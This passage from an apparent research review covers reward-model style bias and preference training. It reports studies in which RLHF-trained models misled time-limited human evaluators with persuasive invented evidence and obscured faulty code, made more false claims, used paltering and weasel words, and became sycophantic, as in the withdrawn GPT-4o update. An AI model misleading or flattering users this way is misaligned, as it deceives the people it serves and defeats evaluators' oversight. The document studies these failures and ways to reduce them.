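The version with three targets reduced easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had given these pairs less weight because they favoured length, but they also taught the model not to refuse unnecessarily. Restoring their normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

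Using separate targets for each subject area avoided this side effect, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, the gains may be smaller on other tests.

### Where the preference for style comes from

A low hard score can mean that a reward model strongly favours style, or that it barely notices errors and so lets even a mild preference for style decide. A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose that accuracy contributes c to the log-odds of choosing the correct answer, and that style adds s on easy comparisons and subtracts s on hard ones. Then

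c = (log-odds of easy accuracy + log-odds of hard accuracy) / 2

s = (log-odds of easy accuracy − log-odds of hard accuracy) / 2

This treats all errors and all differences in style as equally large, which they aren't. But the values of c predict the normal accuracy of every model in the next table to within two points.

| Base model | Training data | Source | Easy | Hard | Error recognition (c) | Pull of style (s) |
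|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Skywork v0.2 | Wang, Donoway and Murfet | 87.6% | 42.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork v0.2 | Wang, Donoway and Murfet | 86.2% | 46.6% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Skywork v0.2 | Wang and colleagues | 86.5% | 63.3% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 91.9% | 70.1% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 97.0% | 86.5% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
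| Llama 3.3 70B | HelpSteer3, code only | Wang and colleagues | 94.0% | 52.2% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HelpSteer3, English | Wang and colleagues | 92.1% | 71.1% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HelpSteer3, multilingual | Wang and colleagues | 86.5% | 80.0% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

With the Skywork-Reward-V2 data, Llama scored 16 points higher than Qwen on hard comparisons. Style affected both about equally, but Llama was better at recognising errors. With Llama 3.3 70B as the base, changing the training data shifted the effect of style from 0.2 to 1.3. The base model still matters somewhat, since style affected the 70B model less than the smaller models trained on the same Skywork v0.2 data. Those results come from different teams with different training and scoring methods, so part of that gap may not be due to the base model.

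Instructions to annotators probably explain some of the differences. For HelpSteer3's code data, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and style influenced the resulting reward model more than any other in the table. The multilingual data came from a different annotation company, but its languages, prompts and answer lengths differed too, so the annotators may not be the reason for its low figure.

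AI labels aren't clearly worse than human ones on this evidence. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared reward models from one series, each trained on 60,000 pairs. The model trained on Nectar, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, scored 54.1% for overall accuracy. Of the models trained on human choices, the one using the Helpful and Harmless dataset scored 60.1% and the one using Chatbot Arena scored 52.2%. But the three datasets contain different prompts and answers, and overall accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of style.

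A reward model can also learn to prefer style when every label is correct. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier research in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across public datasets. If longer answers are often better, all those labels could be right. A reward model that struggles to judge content would still learn to favour length, because length helps predict which answer was chosen in the training data. RM-Bench's hard comparisons are designed so that the longer answer is always wrong.

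The base model or the training process may contribute a little by itself. In Wu's experiment with swapped labels, scores rose slightly with length even when the labels contained no information. *Patterning in Practice* also suggests that data and base model interact. Weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B raised hard accuracy by 16 points in a smaller Gemma model and 14 in a larger one, but by only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

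None of these studies varies the source of the labels (human or AI) and the base model separately on the same pairs. A direct test would have people and an AI model label the same pairs, then train several base models on each set of labels. It would also need a set of pairs with fact-checked labels in which longer and shorter answers win equally often. If reward models trained on that set still favoured long answers, the bias would have to come from the base model or the training method, not from the labellers or a real link between length and quality.

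## Evidence from trained and deployed language models

After preference training, language models have convinced more people of wrong answers, made more false claims and agreed more often with users' mistakes. It is harder to show that faulty labels caused these changes. Researchers have traced a bias towards bold text from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. Most studies of false claims, however, show only that a policy adopts whatever its reward favours, and they assume that annotators' mistakes distorted the reward. In the best-known experiment, the reward could hardly have tracked the truth even if every label had been correct.

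### Wrong answers that convince more people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. The study compared how often a model was right with how often people with limited time believed it was right.

The first task was reading comprehension, using passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. The model chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. The team trained Llama 2 7B twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena visitors rather than paid annotators.

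The second task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges with about 34 tests each. The team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with this crude reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

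Wen's team then hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python. On each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions, written by the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The team paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

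| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The model's true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by chance. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the model failed. Evaluators put in no less effort with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

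Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more persuasive. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the bug easy to find.

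As a control, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

The team also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activations. Their detector did little better than guessing, although it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

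### A partial re-run and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran this experiment, intending to build on it, and found problems in the code that they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that guessed on those questions and got all the others right would score about 56 or 57%, so accuracy had very little room to rise, whatever the reward.

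The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument without the passage, so they could judge whether the argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. In the earlier model of missed errors, this corresponds to a noticing rate close to zero. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the policy learned to pick the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Training could reward it for defending that letter well but not for reading the passage more carefully.

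They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the general reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B because the passages were too long for Llama 2. They also asked the policy to reason before answering instead of justifying its answer afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages explains most of the improvement. Even then, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts.

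Chandna and colleagues showed that preference training can make this kind of model more accurate. They did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether people would find the model's remaining mistakes easier or harder to spot. A model can become more persuasive when it is wrong even if its accuracy improves.

They also didn't retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. The task-specific reward model never saw the passages either. The programming experiment had a milder version of this problem. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

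Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because a reward model that can't see the passage stands in for a person who has no time to read a long document, and that popular training software often truncates texts. They added that they had neither prompted the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing passages. They also say that the human judges in the study that inspired this design had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

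The reply is reasonable for some tasks, such as long research reports that no annotator will check. But it doesn't fit the paper's description of its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline", because developers normally try to give both models the information they need.

The experiment shows that the reward shaped the policy and that the resulting policy misled people, but it doesn't show that faulty labels produced the reward. The programming reward used no human labels, and in the reading task even a reward model trained on perfect labels would have had no passage to check the arguments against.

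### More detail and more false claims

Long answers contain more facts, so more of their content can be wrong. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic checker, FActScore, to count the true and false facts in biographies that versions of Llama 2 70B wrote about 183 people. FActScore split each biography into single facts and checked them against reference texts.

In the ordinary training, the model first imitated 3,200 human-written answers and then learned from pairs of its own answers through DPO. *FLAME* also introduces a "factuality-aware" version of each stage.

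| Version of Llama 2 70B | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Ordinary imitation | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Ordinary imitation, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Factuality-aware imitation | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| Factuality-aware imitation and DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
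| Llama 2 Chat, released by Meta | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

Training the model to imitate human answers roughly doubled the number of false facts in its biographies, before any preference training. Ordinary DPO then raised the number of false facts by another 31%, while true facts rose by 17% and the biographies grew 22% longer. DPO also increased the number of false facts on two other sets of factual questions, but the share of facts that were true rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on one set and fell from 54.4% to 52.9% on the other. Answers can therefore contain more false facts and still be more accurate on average.

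In the DPO stage, the model scored its own answers for how well they followed the instructions, and these scores, rather than human annotators, determined which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The results show that a policy can become wordier and make more false claims when its reward favours detailed answers, but they don't show what effect human labels would have had. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on human preferences, made the most false claims, but Meta's data and training differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

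A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that false claims can also increase when the labels generally favour the more accurate text. The researchers used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of biographies. The chosen biography in each pair came from a model that could look things up, and the rejected one from a model that couldn't. On average, 55% of the claims in the chosen biographies were true, compared with 39% in the rejected ones. After training, the share of true claims in the model's own biographies fell from 35.7% to 23.5%.

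Lin and colleagues think the model learned to state the kind of facts it would have needed to look up. When they instead paired the model's own unaided answers and used FActScore to pick the better one in each pair, the share of true facts rose to 41.6%. Developers therefore can't assume that a policy's false claims come from annotators who preferred false answers.

The factuality-aware method builds on this result by first having the model sort prompts by whether they call for factual answers. For those that do, the model is trained on answers sampled from its own base model instead of human-written ones, which may contain facts it never learned. In the DPO stage, a separate fact-checker scores four of the model's answers to each factual prompt, and the most and least accurate become an extra training pair. The method drops a pair if one answer follows the instructions much better than the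 other.

Compared with ordinary training, the full method cut false facts from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography. On general requests, an AI judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so by that measure it was no less helpful. Ordinary imitation followed by training on only the fact-checked pairs cut false facts further, to 23.9, but the win rate dropped to 40.8%. Even the full method produced about twice as many false facts as the base model, although its biographies also contained many more true ones.

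### Mixed results on truthfulness

Preference training barely changed accuracy when Lin's team tested models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Accuracy on the single-answer questions was 30.8% before ordinary DPO and 30.5% afterwards, and all seven versions the team trained scored between 29.9% and 31.8%. The team suggests that training can change how models write long answers without changing which short answer they pick.

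In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of the crowdworkers' comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Accuracy on the same benchmark fell by an average of 25%, whether the final stage used DPO or a separate reward model.

But most of that drop came earlier, when the models learned to imitate the chosen answers. Another language model had written those answers, so they could have contained facts that the smaller models didn't know, as in *FLAME*. The study had no comparison group trained to imitate the rejected answers, so it can't show whether crowdworkers' choices caused the drop or any answers from the same source would have.

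However, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 when answering from a supplied text, perhaps because annotators could check its answers against that text.

### Confidence and misleading language

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites research by Leng and colleagues in which preference training biased models towards expressing high certainty even when they were wrong. This fits the finding by Fein and colleagues that public reward models favour confident answers, and crowdworkers' tendency to rate assertive answers higher. These results make it plausible that annotators' trust in a confident tone is passed on to the policy, but they come from different models and different people, so they don't show this happening in any one system.

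*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language. On the Marketplace benchmark, paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) rose by 57.8% after RLHF, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words (evasive phrasing) by 26.8%. Evaluators were also more satisfied with the answers.

The effects were much smaller on two other benchmarks. All four measures rose by 7.9% to 9.9% on one and by 4.1% to 9.8% on the other, which covered political topics. Results from Marketplace alone would greatly exaggerate the typical effect.

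Unverified claims may be true, so these figures don't measure errors directly. Preference training seems to have increased both unverified claims and weasel words, perhaps because evaluators are unlikely to penalise either without checking. Its effect may therefore not simply be to make models more confident. The comparison shows that the policy changed after training, but not that labelling mistakes caused the change.

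### Agreement with users' mistakes

The evidence covers more of the path from labels to policy for sycophancy than for other false claims. Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This result and their best-of-N tests both support the link from reward to policy.

For the link from labels to reward, they rely on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Together, the two studies provide reasonable evidence that a preference for agreement in the labels affects the trained policy. Neither study tested this directly by changing the labels, retraining the reward model and measuring the effect on a policy, as researchers did for bold text.

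Shapira's team also expects more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, but hasn't tested this. A person whose question contains a mistake may believe it, and will then tend to prefer an answer that agrees. An independent annotator is less likely to share the mistake. If the team is right, ratings from a chatbot's own users should be especially risky.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

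In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

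The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

These ratings differ from the comparisons that developers buy from annotators, because a user rates one answer to their own question, usually without seeing an alternative or following any guidelines. Evidence about one group therefore may not apply to the other. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they doubt that we can learn much from Wen's experiment about ordinary training on annotators' feedback.

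OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness to its training. The company gave the new model to a small group of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage were positive. If users like agreement, such a test will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason that training did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the user results were good. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release.

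The episode shows that a behaviour many users seemed to like in testing can reach a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company did not publish results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, so it inferred that user ratings affected the model's behaviour through that reward. The main complaints were about flattery and emotional validation, so the case is only indirect evidence about well-written factual errors.

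## Asking about each criterion separately

A developer can ask about accuracy and style in separate questions and combine the answers afterwards, which helps show whether an annotator missed an error or forgave it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement among crowdworkers was five to seven points higher when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. But ratings on separate criteria can still be closely correlated, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers recovered the intended order of quality better when they chose between two documents than when they filled in rubrics.

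### A protocol for accuracy and style

Each criterion needs a narrow definition. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of HelpSteer2, defined correctness as including all the relevant facts without errors, which combines completeness and accuracy. In the Great Fire pair, A has no errors but leaves out the wind and the cathedral, while B includes them but gets the year wrong, so two careful annotators could disagree about which is more "correct". They would be much less likely to disagree about whether an answer contains a false statement.

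A fact-checker then compares each answer's claims with sources before anyone judges the prose. The developer can list the claims separately so that the checker never sees the polished version. The checker marks each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". A second person, who hasn't seen the marks, judges which answer is better written. Using different people matters because one judgment tends to affect the next, as Hosking and colleagues' test with swapped answers suggested.

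For the Great Fire pair, the stored record would look like this:

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the sources support | 3 | 6 |
| Claims the sources contradict | 0 | 1 (the year) |
| Claims marked "cannot tell" | 0 | 0 |
| Better written? | No | Yes |

"Cannot tell" is not the same as a tie. In the earlier model of missed errors, 30% of annotators noticed the wrong year and the rest guessed, so A won only 61% of the accuracy comparisons. Recording the guesses as ties would shrink the gap as much as the guessing does. If those annotators said "cannot tell" instead and the developer left their answers out, A would win 88% of the remaining comparisons and the reward model would learn the full gap, but the developer would lose 70% of the labels. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an annotator who firmly believes the fire happened in 1665 won't say "cannot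 tell".

### Three ways to combine the answers

A policy trains on one reward, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the criteria. Suppose A leads by 2 points on accuracy and B leads by 1 point on style, as in the earlier model.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If style has a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of w, A leads B by 2w − 1 and wins whenever w is above 0.5. But enough polish can always make up for an error. With equal weights, a version of B with 3 points of polish would beat A.

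Noisy labels also distort the effect of the weights. If 70% of annotators guess about accuracy, the reward model learns an accuracy gap of only 0.47 instead of 2. With equal weights, B would then lead by 0.53, which is worse than its lead of 0.37 from overall preferences. The developer would need to weight accuracy more than 2.1 times as heavily as style to put A ahead. Equal weights therefore favour whichever criterion annotators find easier to judge, which is usually style. Tuning the weights on a set of fact-checked pairs would correct for this.

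Under an accuracy threshold, any answer with a contradicted claim fails, and style decides only between answers that pass. A therefore beats B, however polished B is. This rule suits questions about medical doses better than casual history questions, because a trivial error fails an answer just as a dangerous one does. A policy can also pass by saying very little, and if the checker misses an error, the answer passes and style decides again.

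Optimisation under a constraint applies to the whole policy rather than to single pairs. The developer asks for the best average style, provided that the error rate stays below a limit. Training then maximises

style − λ × error

and raises λ whenever the policy makes too many errors, or lowers it when there is room to spare. Suppose the limit is 5%, the reference model writes A and B equally often, and the drift penalty β is 0.1. B counts as one error and A as none, so the odds of B against A are exp((1 − λ) / 0.1). With λ at zero, the policy almost always writes B. Training pushes λ up until it settles at about 1.29, where the odds are 1 to 19 and the policy writes B 5% of the time.

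| Rule | What the developer chooses | Result for the Great Fire pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | How much accuracy counts | A wins if accuracy has more than half the weight of style |
| Threshold | Which errors disqualify an answer | A wins, however polished B is |
| Constraint | How many errors to tolerate | The policy writes B 5% of the time |

A tolerated error rate is easier to explain to a user than a weight, but it depends on accurate measurement. If checkers catch 30% of false answers, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of about 17%. A policy can also stay within an average limit while having a high error rate on one subject.

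### Helpfulness and safety in Safe RLHF

Dai's team used the third rule. Their crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, while the other is a refusal that mentions the legal risks. The first ranks higher for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness, so an annotator who can give only one label has to decide which criterion matters more.

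To test the value of separate labels, the team also collected single overall preferences on answers from the first of its three training rounds. Researchers inspected 10% of the labels and recorded the share they approved.

| Label | Agreement among crowdworkers | Researchers' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, asked separately | 69.00% | At least 90% |
| Safety, asked separately | 66.53% | At least 90% |
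| One overall preference | 61.65% | Below 80% |

If all the disagreements were independent mistakes, these agreement rates would mean that annotators were right 81% of the time about helpfulness, 79% about safety and 74% about the overall preference. The gain is worthwhile, but asking about each criterion separately may not explain all of it. The safety question came with 14 defined categories, and clearer instructions alone could raise agreement.

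Separate scores need one more ingredient before a constraint can work. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so "harm below zero" would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues solved this by training their harm model, which they call a cost model, on the rankings and the safe-or-unsafe marks together:

loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

C is the harm score, and s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers by harm, and the other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A fact-checker's marks could set the zero point of an accuracy score in the same way.

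A policy that learned from the single labels became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with the full method. The full method differed in both its separate scores and its constraint, so the team also trained policies on the separate scores with a fixed weight for harm in place of the constraint, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the constraint on both goals, as judged by GPT-4. In principle, some fixed weight should do about as well as the constraint, since λ settles at a particular value. The team tried nothing between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have closed part of the gap.

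Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. These improvements are evidence for the whole procedure, which included searching for prompts that made the previous model fail. The team ran the single-label version for only one round, so its performance after three is unknown.

The constraint also allows some harmful answers. The researchers originally wanted every answer to be safe, but this is hard to enforce in training, so they limited the average harm score instead. Very safe answers can then offset a few harmful ones. Similarly, if the developer averaged accuracy scores rather than counting false answers, very accurate answers could offset a few false ones.

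### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics separate the criteria further by giving each prompt its own list, and several teams report gains from using them as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies trained with rubrics scored higher than the starting models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions, and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rubrics also helped AI judges of every size pick the preferred answer, and small judges improved the most. *Open Rubric System* (2026) scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, against 84.1 for the best open reward model that outputs a single score. But its judge has 235 billion parameters, so size may account for some of the lead.

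In a smaller experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each. On 81 test prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer became 33% shorter. Answers usually get longer when annotators reward length. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then fell with further training on the same criteria.

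Fixed criteria can also miss some errors. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of the policy's answers during training and adds criteria for errors that the original rubric overlooked. On three benchmarks, this improved results by up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone.

None of these results isolates the effect of asking separate questions, because a good rubric also gives the judge information. For example, the rubric line "states that the fire started in 1666" contains the answer. For comparison, legal annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) wrote rubrics from reference answers. Rules or an AI model then scored the candidate answers, and people checked the resulting pairs. In a spot check on 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another, and with the automatic verdicts, about 80% of the time.

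The team then tested what helped AI judges to pick the better of two answers in this set of 1,331 Chinese legal pairs:

| Judge | Question and answers only | With a reference answer | With a rubric it wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | 78.2% |

Reference answers helped all four model judges. Rubrics that the judges wrote themselves made little difference to three and lowered the fourth's score by nearly nine points. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and missed the legal point at issue. The test somewhat favours reference answers, because the annotators had used them to write the rubrics behind the labels. Even so, breaking a judgment into parts seems to help a judge little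 when it has nothing new to check against.

Rubrics can also reintroduce mixed criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and rewards both for matching people's overall preferences. If annotators chose a fluent but false answer, the most successful rubric would be one that favoured that answer.

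### Building criteria into the data

A dataset can also attach a criterion to each comparison. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) created test pairs for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, each with a written criterion. Three annotators decided which answer was better by that criterion, or called a tie. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

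Their reward model receives the criterion as an instruction, so it can score the same answer differently for accuracy and for style. It chose the right answer 73.7% of the time when the test excluded ties and 65.4% when it included them. That is about 20 points better than the model it started from, but a weak basis for an accuracy threshold. GPT-4o also wrote the criteria for the 69,000 training pairs of this kind. Each criterion had to favour one of two existing answers, so it may not be the real reason for preferring that answer.

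*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a criterion and builds the pairs around it. For a criterion such as "cite primary sources", a language model writes prompts where sources might matter, and several models write 20 answers to each. One AI judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, and another scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. The method keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion score between half and two standard deviations higher on overall quality.

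For each pair, it then compares the gap on the criterion, Δ₁, with the gap in overall quality, Δ₂:

attribution ratio = Δ₁ / max(Δ₁, Δ₂)

If the chosen answer leads by 3 points on citations and 6 points overall, the ratio is 0.5. Something other than citations probably explains much of the overall lead, and the method drops the pair because the ratio is below 0.6. If the answer leads by 6 points on citations and 3 overall, the ratio is 1. That ratio doesn't prove that the citations caused the overall lead, since the answer might have gained both leads by being longer.

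A model trained on 20,000 of these synthetic pairs did better than one trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 35.0% against 32.3% on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and 74.5 against 59.0 on a creative writing test. On IFBench and a Chinese legal test, choosing pairs with both the criterion-based judge and the overall judge worked better than using either alone. Pairs chosen by the criterion-based judge alone gave 31.0% on IFBench, slightly below the 31.7% from the overall judge alone, but gave the higher score on the legal test, 44.1 against 42.5. Each result comes from a single training run.

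The method handles fluent falsehoods poorly because it requires the chosen answer to win on both the criterion and overall quality. If the criterion is accuracy and the overall judge wrongly prefers B for its prose, the two judges disagree and the method discards the Great Fire pair. It would train on errors that the overall judge already penalises and skip many of those it misses. Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't resolved conflicts between separate objectives.

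### Two ratings that move together

In HelpSteer, the ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone could explain 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so the other three ratings added only about 0.3 percentage points.

In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose to 0.943, so the two ratings shared about 89% of their variation. HelpSteer2 suggests that accuracy now determines how helpful an answer is, because nearly all the answers were coherent. This is plausible, but the definition of correctness may also contribute, since an answer that includes all the relevant facts is bound to be helpful.

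A rough calculation suggests that some of the overlap comes from the annotators themselves. In the final data, weighted kappa was about 0.79 for both ratings. If kappa is treated as a measure of reliability, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If each annotator's mistakes about correctness were unrelated to their mistakes about helpfulness, the two averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same quality. The actual correlation is higher, so the same mistakes probably affected both ratings, which means the second rating isn't an independent check on the first. This could be a halo effect, or annotators could have missed an error and marked both ratings too high.

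Verbosity, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues argued that rating verbosity separately keeps a reward model from treating length as quality, because the model has to predict verbosity as its own score.

In their later work on HelpSteer2-Preference, however, Wang and colleagues found that the extra ratings didn't improve the result:

| RewardBench category | Five ratings | Helpfulness only |
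|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Harder chat | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |

They suggest that the five objectives may conflict during training, and point out that a single rating needs no weighted sum. The overall gap is small and could be due to chance, since RewardBench has only 2,985 items. The five-rating model also did slightly better on the harder chat pairs, where subtle differences matter most. RewardBench tests agreement with a single verdict per pair, so it can't give a model credit for identifying an answer as well written but false. Still, the result shows that a developer shouldn't expect four extra ratings from the same person to improve an ordinary reward model.

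### Lawyers' choices and rubrics

*JudgmentBench* is the most careful comparison of human choices with human rubric scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. Fifty-one practising lawyers alternated between tasks where they chose between two documents and tasks where they scored each document with a rubric that legal experts had written.

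A lawyer's choice matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A choice took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score 4.73 minutes. Pooling the lawyers' judgments widened the gap. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. Adding lawyers can average out random errors in choices, but it doesn't help when the rubric measures something other than what the intended order reflects.

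The individual rubric lines explain part of the problem. In about three quarters of comparisons, documents of different quality received the same mark on a given line. When an excellent document and a good one received different marks, the excellent one scored higher only 55% of the time. Experts had written these rubrics, so legal knowledge wasn't enough to produce lines that separated the documents by quality.

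The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. The researchers therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker documents to make them longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If length helps a longer document as much as it hurts a shorter one, half of that fall, or 13.3 points, is the effect of length. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it was associated with length. The remaining 7 points would give a win rate of 57% between documents of equal length. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures cover different pairs, and the lawyers didn't score the rewritten documents with rubrics.

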